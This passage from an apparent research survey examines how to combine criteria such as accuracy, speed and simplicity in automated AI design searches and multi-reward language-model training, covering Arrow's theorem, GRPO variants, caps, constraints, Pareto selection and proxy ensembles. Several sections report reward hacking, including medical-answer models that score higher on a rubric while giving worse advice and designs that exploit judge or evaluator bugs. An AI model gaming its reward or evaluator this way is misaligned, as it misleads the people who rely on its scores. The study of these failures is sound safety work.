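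Ranks don't remove the dependence on other candidates. Gordienko and colleagues studied 57 subjects from a benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and output length of language models. On world history, averaging the three ranks put Claude 3 Opus ahead of GPT-3.5 in a group of 15 models. Adding Llama-2, the least accurate of all, reversed their order. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

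Comparing designs in pairs and preferring the one that does better on more criteria avoids these reversals, but the preferences can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 subjects. A search that keeps one champion and replaces it whenever a challenger wins on most criteria could return to the same designs indefinitely.

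### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings escapes every such defect. Arrow was thinking of voters who rank policies or candidates, but the proof also works for criteria that rank designs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, a rule should meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any combination of rankings.
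- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion puts one design above another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it is not tied.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two designs in the result depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

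With three or more designs, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions. A designer therefore has to drop at least one of them or use more information than rankings contain.

Weak Pareto is hard to reject, since a rule without it could prefer a design that is worse on every criterion. Non-dictatorship is much easier to give up. A dictator among voters is objectionable, but a designer may reasonably let performance decide every comparison and use quality to break ties. But exact ties are rare when performance is measured finely, so quality would hardly count.

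A search can also do without a complete ranking, because it only needs some good parents. For cases where no candidate beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest keeping the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, and on 21 more, one model beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

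Gordienko and colleagues reject the unrestricted domain condition for benchmarks because metrics behave in systematic ways. Small models tend to be fast, for example, while accuracy may peak at a larger size. If the models can be ordered so that every metric has a single peak, and the number of metrics is odd, majority comparisons never form a cycle. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related argument about moral values. A criterion's ranking of given alternatives can't change, unlike a voter's, so the aggregation rule doesn't have to handle every possible ranking.

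This helps less in automated research, where the designer fixes the rule before the candidates exist and can't check in advance how the criteria will rank them. With only two criteria, such as performance and quality, every disagreement is a tie, so majority comparison can't resolve it.

Philosophers of science disagree about a very similar problem, choosing between theories by their simplicity, scope and fit to data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samir Okasha argues that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of this choice, while Michael Morreau gives a reason to think it does not apply.

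Averaging ranks gives up independence, which is why Llama-2 could reverse the order of two other models. This matters little if the comparison group never changes, because a percentile against a fixed list of reference designs is just another fixed scale, which new candidates can't affect. But the repository in the Alpha Jungle system grows. When new formulas have turnover between that of two candidates, the gap between the candidates on that criterion widens, even though neither has changed.

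The remaining way out is to use more information than rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that cardinal scores, which measure distances, help only if they are also comparable across voters or, here, across criteria. A designer therefore has to know how much accuracy a given gain in simplicity is worth, which is the exchange rate that ranks were supposed to make unnecessary. Grades can also work, for example by ordering designs by their median grade, but only if the graders share a common standard, so that "excellent" means as much for simplicity as for accuracy.

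### Weights when one model learns from several rewards

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on weights concerns language models trained on several rewards at once, such as correctness, brevity and format. A common training method is GRPO, the baseline in ASI-Evolve's search for learning algorithms. The model generates a group of answers to each question. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

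The rescaling comes after the addition, so the reward that varies most can dominate, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *Decomposer* (2026) point out. *MO-GRPO* adds that this makes training vulnerable to reward hacking, and it adjusts each reward for its variance.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, identifies a further loss of information. When GRPO compares two answers on two pass-or-fail rewards and one answer earns neither, the other gets a result of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO rescales each reward within the group before adding them, so that earning both gives 1.41. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves more generally that under GRPO all combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum produce the same training signal, while rescaling each reward first can give them different signals.

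Weights set an exchange rate between rewards, so treating equal totals equally is not a fault in itself. Rescaling within the group makes that rate shift again, as min-max scaling does. After rescaling, being correct is worth 4.0 units when one of 16 answers is correct and 1.9 when eight are. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method is still an implicit weighting, in which conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

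The change mostly helped. The NVIDIA team trained a small model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition, the model reached 29.4% accuracy with the new method and 23.1% with GRPO. The new method also produced fewer answers that were too long.

When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length in a larger model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. A likely explanation is that a weight determines which tradeoffs raise the total score, and the result depends on which tradeoffs are available to the model. If a model can shorten its answers with little loss of correctness, any weight large enough to outweigh that loss will make it do so.

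The team had more success when it gave the length reward only to correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight then had a steady effect.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights during training, because some objectives reach their ceiling early and fixed weights then waste effort on them. One of its methods favours objectives on which the model still has much to learn and whose improvement also helps the others. It began with equal weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which takes longer to learn. With GRPO, accuracy matched the best of three fixed weightings, at 83.6%, while answers averaged 650 tokens,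 compared with 831 to 861 under the fixed weightings.

Weights of this kind no longer reflect what the researchers want, because they change with the progress of training and the method takes no human preferences as input. In an evolutionary search, scores from different rounds would also not be comparable unless the system rescored its archive every time the weights changed.

### When rough weights are good enough

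The results with fixed weights in that experiment suggest that precise weights often don't matter. Accuracy was 83.6% when it had half of the total weight, 83.0% when it had a third, and 83.5% when it had a quarter.

Weights affect the order of two candidates only if the criteria rank them differently. If one candidate is better on every criterion, any positive weights put it first. Two unrelated criteria rank half of all pairs differently, but this falls to 14% if they have a correlation of 0.9 and both follow a bell curve. Gordienko and colleagues found the same tendency with majority comparisons. Three measures of accuracy gave a consistent ranking every time, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 81% of cases. Real conflicts are harder to resolve. For two other models that Lu and colleagues tried, shorter answers meant lower accuracy, and even adaptive weights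 helped little.

Criteria that generally agree about candidates may still disagree about the best ones. If two designs on the Pareto front have different scores, each must beat the other on at least one criterion, so the criteria disagree about every such pair. Rough weights are good enough for discarding poor designs, but the choice among the best designs can depend heavily on the exact weights.

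The agreement can also end during the search, once some candidates exploit the judge. The weight then determines how much lost performance an inflated grade can offset. If one grade point counts as much as two points of accuracy, a design with four undeserved grade points can rank above one that doesn't exploit the judge and is almost eight points more accurate.

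## Other ways to combine criteria

A weighted sum lets an inflated grade make up for lost performance. Other rules restrict or forbid such trades. To compare the rules, take two designs with scores from 0 to 1 for performance, speed and simplicity. Design X scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, so it works well and runs fast, but its code is very complicated. Design Y scores 0.65 on all three.

| Rule | X | Y | Preferred design |
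|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.650 | X |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.27 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.65 | Y |

The mean is wrong for anyone who would refuse to use X, but not for researchers who care little about simplicity, since they should want X.

### Products and minimums

Under the mean, X's leads in performance and speed add up to 0.60, which outweighs its deficit of 0.55 in simplicity. Under the product, proportional changes matter. Doubling X's simplicity to 0.20 would double its score, while raising its performance to the maximum would add only about 5%. X would need a simplicity of 0.30 to match Y's score. A gain in one component can still offset a loss in another, but the lower a component already is, the larger the gain needed to offset a further loss in it. If any component is zero, the total is zero.

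The product also removes the problem of units, because multiplying one component by 100 multiplies every candidate's total by 100. But the ranking depends on where each scale has its zero. If simplicity ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, X would score 0.99 and Y 0.70, and X would win. This is a problem for a judge's grades, which usually have no natural zero. With a weighted sum, the ranking can change when a scale is stretched, but not when its zero moves.

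The minimum counts only the lowest component, so a high score on one component can't make up for a low score on another. Y therefore ties with a design that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65. The minimum is also awkward for a search that makes small edits, because Y's three components are equally low and improving just one leaves the score unchanged. If a harsh judge rarely gives more than 0.4 and the measured components are mostly above that, the minimum is usually the judge's grade, and the search mostly optimizes for that grade.

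### How a sum invites neglect

The typical way to exploit a sum is to neglect the criteria that are hard to improve and gain points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this in language models trained to answer medical questions. A judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. This setting differs from a search over designs, but a summed fitness function combines scores in the same way.

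Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on this kind of list from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

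The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and counted a group only if every criterion in it held, which amounts to multiplying ones and zeros. Naming an item now lowered the reward by 0.3 points, and a model trained this way recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the first model's answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone did not cause the loss.

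The full method also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, far below the original 54.1, so the sum was only part of the problem. A sum does not always do damage. In creative and other writing tasks, two judges who saw no criteria almost always preferred the model trained on the plain sum. A sum seems most dangerous where one decision, such as whether to call an ambulance, matters more than everything else in the answer.

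### Caps and sigmoids

A cap gives no credit above a certain level. With a cap of 0.7 on each component, X's components count as 0.7, 0.7 and 0.10, for a mean of 0.50, and Y's score stays at 0.65. The cap limits how much a strong component can offset a weak one, but it also removes any reason to improve a component past the cap.

A sigmoid is a smooth cap that flattens at the bottom as well as at the top. As a result, a component that is already very poor can get worse at almost no cost, which is a weakness of averaged sigmoids like those in ASI-ARCH. The logarithm of a sigmoid flattens only at the top:

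| Change in x | Gain in σ(x) | Gain in log σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An average of sigmoids therefore favours work on middling components, while a sum of their logarithms favours work on the worst.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the logarithmic version from probabilities. Its reward models learn from pairs of answers, and the sigmoid of the difference between two rewards is the estimated probability that people prefer the first answer. An answer counts as good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, so the estimated probability that it is good is the sigmoid of its reward minus the reference's reward. If the judgments on different criteria are independent, the probability that the answer is good on all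 of them is the product of these sigmoids, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the sigmoids' logarithms.

If the scores of X and Y were such probabilities, X would have a 9% chance of being good on all three criteria, and Y a 27% chance. Adding the raw rewards would miss some such differences. In the paper's example, one answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. Adding raw rewards amounts to multiplying odds, which gives 81 for both answers (9 × 9 for the first, 0.82 × 99 for the second). But the first answer has a 0.81 probability of being good on both criteria, about 1.8 times that of the second.

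The team used this rule to train a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. The logarithmic rule produced more answers that scored above the original model's median on both criteria than the best of nine weighted sums did. In separate experiments with one criterion at a time, the logarithm also reduced shortcuts that the reward models score highly. Models trained for helpfulness formatted fewer answers as lists, and models trained for harmlessness advised people to see a professional less often.

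Another experiment with both criteria is closer to automated search. The team sampled up to 191 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. The logarithmic rule again did better, and the answers it chose had more balanced scores on the two criteria. This experiment involved no training, so the improvement came from ranking the same answers differently.

The reference answers take the place of weights. With a low reference for harmlessness, most answers quickly count as harmless enough, and the optimisation shifts to helpfulness. A designer must still decide what is good enough on each criterion, which may be easier than stating an exchange rate. The choice of reference matters, because applying the logarithm of a sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw rewards. The rule also assumes that the components are independent, so if two of them measure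 nearly the same thing, it penalises a single fault twice.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) looks more closely at where the flattening should start, using judges that score each criterion by the odds of "yes" against "no". On one dataset, criteria that an answer met scored about 22 units higher on average than criteria it failed. A standard sigmoid is practically flat beyond 5 units from zero, so it turns most confident judgments into a 0 or a 1.

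Summing raw scores ranked a whole group of answers correctly, by the number of criteria each answer truly met, in 75.3% of groups. Summing sigmoids did so in 74.6%, and counting passes in only 31.4%, because it produces many ties.

They also tried to equalise the effective weights by giving every criterion the same gap between met and unmet. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to do this. One reason is that scaling up a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its noise. Unequal effective weights are therefore sometimes useful because they give less weight to criteria that a judge can barely assess.

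Fan and colleagues instead cut off each score at a typical low and a typical high value, which they estimate from the current group of answers. This method ranked answers better than any other in their comparison. But because the cut-offs depend on the group, a new candidate could change the order of two others, as it can with min-max scaling.

### Constraints and badly placed thresholds

Requiring a simplicity of at least 0.5 would exclude X, however well it performs. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models, adds such requirements to counter reward hacking. It multiplies the ordinary reward by 1 for each requirement met and by 0 for each one violated, so a single violation reduces the total to zero.

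*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a weighted sum to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. If performance, speed and simplicity were all essential, both X and Y would score zero. When every candidate scores zero, the score can't be used to identify which is closest to passing. A common remedy is to rank the failing candidates by how far they fall short.

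*Cognitive Alpha Mining via LLM-Driven Code-Based Evolution* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes CogAlpha, another system that searches for formulas to predict stock returns. CogAlpha applies thresholds to five metrics of each formula's predictive power. A formula becomes a parent only if it beats the 65th percentile of its generation on all five metrics, and enters the final collection only if it beats the 80th on all five. Each metric also has a fixed minimum, such as 0.005 for the correlation between the formula's values and later returns.

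How strict this is depends on how closely the metrics agree. About one formula in 190 would pass the first threshold if the five were unrelated, and 35% would if they agreed perfectly. Four of the five are variants of the same correlation, so the true share is probably much higher than one in 190. For the same reason, passing all five offers less protection than passing five unrelated metrics would.

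The team also tried stricter pairs of thresholds, at the 80th and 90th percentiles and at the 85th and 95th, and both did worse overall. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the looser thresholds left more parents, which kept the search from settling too early on a few similar formulas. The test moved both thresholds together, so it can't separate the effect of fewer parents from that of a smaller final collection. Since the loosest pair tested did best, an even looser one might have done better still.

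CogAlpha treats quality as a constraint too. Before the system measures a formula, a language model checks whether it is logically consistent and makes economic sense. Other agents try to repair the formulas that fail, and the system discards them only after several failed attempts.

Repeated attempts weaken a constraint if the judge's verdicts vary by chance. A formula with a 20% chance of passing each time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Even with a consistent judge, a search gains nothing by going beyond a threshold. If simpler programs perform slightly worse and the limit is 200 lines, the winners will tend to have just under 200 lines, and those lines may be very long. Designers of neural networks for phones face the same choice between a hard and a soft limit on running time.

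### Strict priority

Strict priority compares designs on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. If performance comes first, X beats Y, and a design with a performance of 0.651 and zeros for speed and simplicity would also beat Y. Because higher quality can't make up for lower performance, this method protects strongly against inflated quality grades. It doesn't protect against a gamed performance test, because a low quality score can't offset the false performance gain.

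*Agent-GWO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolves the instructions and sampling settings of language models. On questions with known answers, fitness is the share of correct answers in a batch. A language model judge also scores logic, creativity and completeness, but these scores only break ties in accuracy. Ties can be common, since a batch of 50 questions allows only 51 different accuracies.

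For questions without a known answer, the fitness function consists entirely of the judge's scores, weighted 0.5 for logic, 0.2 for creativity and 0.3 for completeness. The team calibrated the weights on 200 human-labelled examples. A later passage describes the fitness function as an assessment of reasoning on these three dimensions and does not mention accuracy, so it is not entirely clear which rule the experiments used.

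When performance is measured finely but with some noise, strict priority ranks nearly equal designs by noise, and quality has no influence. Treating small differences as ties lets quality count, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose differences of up to half a point count as ties, and designs A, B and C have accuracies of 80.0, 80.4 and 80.8, with A the simplest and C the most complicated. Then A beats B and B beats C on simplicity, but C beats A on accuracy. Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, keeps strict priority but shuffles the order of the criteria each time it picks a parent.

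Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small code repository, uses a looser rule written in plain English. A coding agent edits the program that trains a language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change. It can run about 100 experiments overnight. The measured score is the number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

The agent's instructions for weighing simplicity are in a separate file. According to the passage quoted in *The Autoresearch Pattern*, an improvement of 0.001 is "Probably not worth it" if it adds 20 lines of hacky code, but the agent should definitely keep it if it comes from deleting code. The agent should also keep an improvement of about zero if the code is much simpler. *Autoresearch*, an article about the repository, quotes another sentence from the file, under which the agent should reject small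 improvements that add "ugly complexity".

This lets simplicity outweigh a small real gain, not just break ties. It implies an exchange rate between lines of code and bits, but leaves the agent to set that rate while judging code it wrote itself. *Project Auto-World* (2026) gives its agent even less guidance. That agent edits a function that helps generate test problems, and is told to lower a network's accuracy on them while keeping the function as simple as possible.

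Small losses can also add up under Karpathy's rule. Suppose the agent accepts a simplification that makes the score worse by 0.0005, since that is about zero. After twenty such steps the total loss is 0.01, ten times the improvement in the quoted example. Comparing each version's score with the best so far, instead of with its predecessor's, would prevent this.

Instructions can also forbid a particular exploit. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) writes prediction models that have to pass interpretability tests, and its prompt instructs it not to memorise the answers. Unlike a constraint in the evaluator, an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

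### Pareto selection

All these rules require someone to decide in advance how the criteria relate. Pareto selection postpones that decision by keeping a range of designs from the Pareto front. X and Y can both be on the front, since each beats the other on at least one criterion. The researchers choose among the designs at the end, when they can see the available trade-offs. The search can also keep balanced designs that no weighted sum would select.

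The best-known method is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. In outline, each generation works like this:

1. The algorithm puts the current designs and their offspring into one pool.
2. It places the undominated designs, which are those on the pool's Pareto front, in a first group. It then sets them aside, finds the undominated designs among the rest for a second group, and so on.
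3. It fills the next generation group by group until a group no longer fits.
4. From that group, it keeps the designs whose neighbours are farthest away, so that the survivors spread out. It keeps the designs at the ends of the range on any criterion first.

The last step protects extreme designs, whether or not they are useful. An empty program performs no task, but no working program can dominate it because none is simpler. A design with terrible performance may also survive if it gets a perfect grade by exploiting a judge's flaws. Requiring a minimum level of performance before a design can join the front removes the worst of these cases.

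Pareto selection also becomes less able to separate good designs from bad ones as criteria are added. Among 100 random designs with unrelated scores, about 5 are undominated on two criteria, 14 on three, 44 on five and 94 on ten. With ten criteria, nearly every design is in the first group, so the algorithm selects designs almost entirely for how much they differ from the others. These numbers are lower when the criteria agree and higher when they conflict.

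*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) combines criteria by taking a weighted average of ranks. Its system searches for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle, while language models keep writing new criteria for scoring them. The system ended up with 42 criteria, each of which ranks all 414 designs. A criterion's weight depends on how well its ranking typically agrees with the others, and it shrinks by a tenth each round.

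Averaging corrected at least one serious error. The researchers had supplied a fixed objective that extrapolates from small puzzles to large ones, and it ranked one design second although nobody had tested that design beyond 320 variables. The combined ranking placed it 172nd. But a search that used only the fixed objective found the fastest solver of all, which needed about a quarter fewer steps on the largest puzzles than the best design from the combined ranking. A second search with the fixed objective got stuck at 640 variables, while a comparable run with the combined ranking reached 1,280.

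Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority of similar objectives can reinforce a shared mistake. The rule can also exclude architectural quality. If simpler designs tend to perform worse, a simplicity score will conflict with dozens of performance measures, and the rule will give it a weight of zero. The system has an agent that can multiply the weights to correct such errors, but it can't correct a weight of zero this way.

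## When several imperfect measures are harder to exploit than one

Zhang and colleagues use 42 criteria because they don't trust any one of them. The usual argument for composite objectives rests on the same idea. Every proxy sometimes gives a bad design a high score, but different proxies tend to overrate different designs, so a design that exploits one should score badly on another.

Every proxy has errors, and proxies with a common origin often share them. Even when the errors differ, exploiting one proxy lowers a design's summed score only if the design loses more on the other proxies than it gains on that one.

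### Averaging random errors

The argument works best when the errors are random. Suppose true quality is normally distributed among candidates with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of k proxies equals true quality plus a normally distributed error with variance s². The errors are independent of true quality, and any two of them have correlation r. The fitness function is the unweighted average of the k proxies.

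Averaging leaves the true quality intact but shrinks the errors. The variance of a sum of k errors consists of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides it by k². The average error therefore has a variance of

v = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The variance of the score is 1 + v, of which true quality contributes 1. The expected true quality of a selected candidate is its score multiplied by 1/(1 + v). With s = 1, this gives:

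| Proxies | Expected quality per point of score | Expected quality of the best-scoring of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| Two, r = 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited number, r = 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.87 |
| Two, r = 0 | 0.67 | 2.05 |
| One without error | 1.00 | 2.51 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because high scores are rarer when errors are small. Two independent proxies are better than any number of proxies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

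In this benign case, the score exaggerates the winner's quality, but more search still finds better designs. With a single proxy, the winner among 10,000 candidates has an expected quality of 2.72, against 1.77 for the winner among 100. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to some ordinary behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than that behaviour does, which doesn't happen here.

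A second proxy can also make selection worse if it is much noisier than the first. Suppose a performance test has an error variance of 1 and a judge's grade has an independent error variance of 4. Their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, so the search would do better with the test alone. Equal weights help only if the judge's error variance is less than three times the test's. With the best weights, 0.8 for the test and 0.2 for the judge, the error variance falls to 0.8. If the correlation between the two errors is above 0.5, the judge's best weight is negative, so a designer who allows only positive weights should leave the judge out.

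In this calculation, the grade is a second measure of the same thing. If researchers value simplicity for its own sake, a grade for simplicity also measures something the performance test doesn't, and leaving it out has a different drawback.

### Errors that the proxies share

The correlation in the formula is between errors, but researchers usually see only scores. If the scores of two proxies have a correlation of 0.9, both proxies may be accurate, with independent errors of variance 0.11, or both may be poor, with errors of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between scores is the same in both cases, but one point of average score predicts 0.95 points of true quality in the first and 0.53 in the second.

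Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can show whether all the judges share an error. If three judges each give a design 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with each judge overrating it by 3. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, and averaging already reduces those. To detect a shared error, researchers need an outside measure of quality.

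The outside measure has errors too. If researchers estimate the judges' errors by comparing them with one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact verifier and a judge that the search never uses.

They express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation is equivalent to more than two.

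Search pressure increases the damage from any remaining error. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant offset in the judges' scores, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by 41%, and halving v would cancel the increase. The result assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. For a search that reacts to earlier scores, it also assumes that errors stay as small and centred on zero whatever the search has already found. An evolutionary search can easily violate this, because the descendants of a candidate that exploits an evaluator tend to inherit the exploit.

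*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training a language model to score well on the average of n reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings of answers. A penalty discourages the language model from departing far from its original behaviour. As n grows, the outcome approaches the one that infinitely many reward models would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That limit is the ideal outcome if the reward models' errors cancel out on average, but if the reward models share a bias, adding more only brings the outcome closer to a biased one.

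Their bound is also much weaker when the penalty is small. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, its constant is at most about 7 when the penalty weight is 1, but can be nearly 5 billion when the weight is 0.1. These are worst cases, and the paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors almost never occur under a bell curve, but errors caused by bugs in an evaluator don't follow one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 10 points to its score, and quality and ordinary error both have a variance of 1, as before. Among candidates that score above 3, about 6% exploit the bug, and the average quality is 1.7. Among those that score above 6, about 99% exploit it, and the average quality is 0.04, barely better than picking at random.

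*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The paper calls an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In one of its models, the score is true quality plus an independent error, and the selector keeps every candidate that scores above a cut-off. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, then raising the cut-off far enough brings average quality back to that of unselected candidates. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the cut-off rises.

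Averaging several proxies doesn't remove a heavy tail in their errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the average of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold a quarter as often as one error does. But the chance still falls as 1/x³, because one enormous error can push the average above the threshold by itself.

The rule for combining proxies therefore matters more here than in the benign case. Suppose the search in the bug example adds a second proxy that doesn't have the bug, and keeps the best-scoring candidate in every 1,000:

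| Fitness function | Share of kept candidates that exploit the bug |
|---|---|
| First proxy alone | over 99% |
| Average of both | 73% |
| Lower of the two | about 1% |
| Average or lower of the two, if both have the bug | over 99% |

The second proxy gives the exploiting candidates ordinary scores. Averaging the two scores halves these candidates' bonus, but that isn't enough to eliminate them. Taking the minimum removes nearly the whole bonus because it uses only the lower score. Neither rule helps if both proxies have the same bug.

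Limiting the range of each proxy also works, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of collapse. This is a better argument for the sigmoids in ASI-ARCH than some that its designers give, since a bug in the loss measurement can add at most half a point to the sum. The drawback is that the same limit applies to a real breakthrough.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text for each and 16,000 strings written by a language model for one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for text with inflated scores raised the reward only slightly. However, they tested only learned reward models, and an evaluator that runs programs may behave differently, since a single division by a number close to zero can produce an enormous score. They also concede that error and quality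 seem not to be independent in practice, as several of their theorems assume they are.

### A search that looks for the cheapest points

So far we have assumed that errors arise by chance and that the search only selects among them. A real search also changes designs in whatever way raises the score.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ever reverses the true order of two options. If one component of a weighted sum reverses the true order of two designs, the sum still ranks them correctly only if the better design's weighted lead on the other components exceeds the worse design's weighted lead on the faulty one. If all components reverse the order, no positive weights can restore it.

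Hackable components can add up to a perfect composite. A proxy that counts only one of the cleaning robot's three rooms is hackable, but if the owner values the rooms equally, the sum of three such proxies, one per room, measures exactly what the owner wants. A sum with positive weights also never reverses the true order if none of its components does.

A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the impossibility result for a robot that may randomise among all behaviours still applies when components are added. Skalse and colleagues show that it also applies when the robot is restricted to behaviours that already score well. They had also proved that, for any finite list of behaviours, some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by excluding lists whose behaviours all lie on a single line when plotted by how often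 they take each action in each situation. The corrected theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer still has to find it.

A composite can measure each of its components perfectly and still omit something its designers value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Limited attention forces trade-offs, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

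Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. The proxy can still rise after that. If no value can go below zero, the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true utility rises with every attribute.
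- Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The optimiser raises the proxy as far as possible.

If the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Gains in other attributes could outweigh this loss. But suppose no feasible state can keep its utility above a given level while any attribute goes to an extreme. Then optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Skalse and colleagues describe the setting as one where increasing an attribute adds less and less value and requires giving up more and more of the others.

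One omitted attribute is enough for the theorem to apply, so adding a quality component protects only the quality it measures. ASI-ARCH's fitness function didn't include peak memory, for example, and its finalists used more memory than the human designs. Still, the theorem is about optimisation taken to its limit, and a search that stopped at the peak in the example would have gained 4 points. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power as a safeguard. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own proposals is to have people update the proxy regularly as the state of the world changes, and the two researchers prove that this can produce value in their model.

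Adding a component can also do harm if it rewards a means to the goal as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except for a small added reward at an intermediate step, which is useful only because it leads to the goal. The added reward is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal, but the agent can collect it continually by staying at the intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state that earns little. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the intermediate step. Similarly, a search that earns points for tidying code could keep tidying and never attempt a better algorithm, if a new algorithm would start out messy.

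### Experiments with several reward models

Many of the experiments on combining imperfect proxies used reward models. Two 2023 studies tested whether ensembles of these models prevent reward hacking, though the networks were tiny by current standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true goal. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

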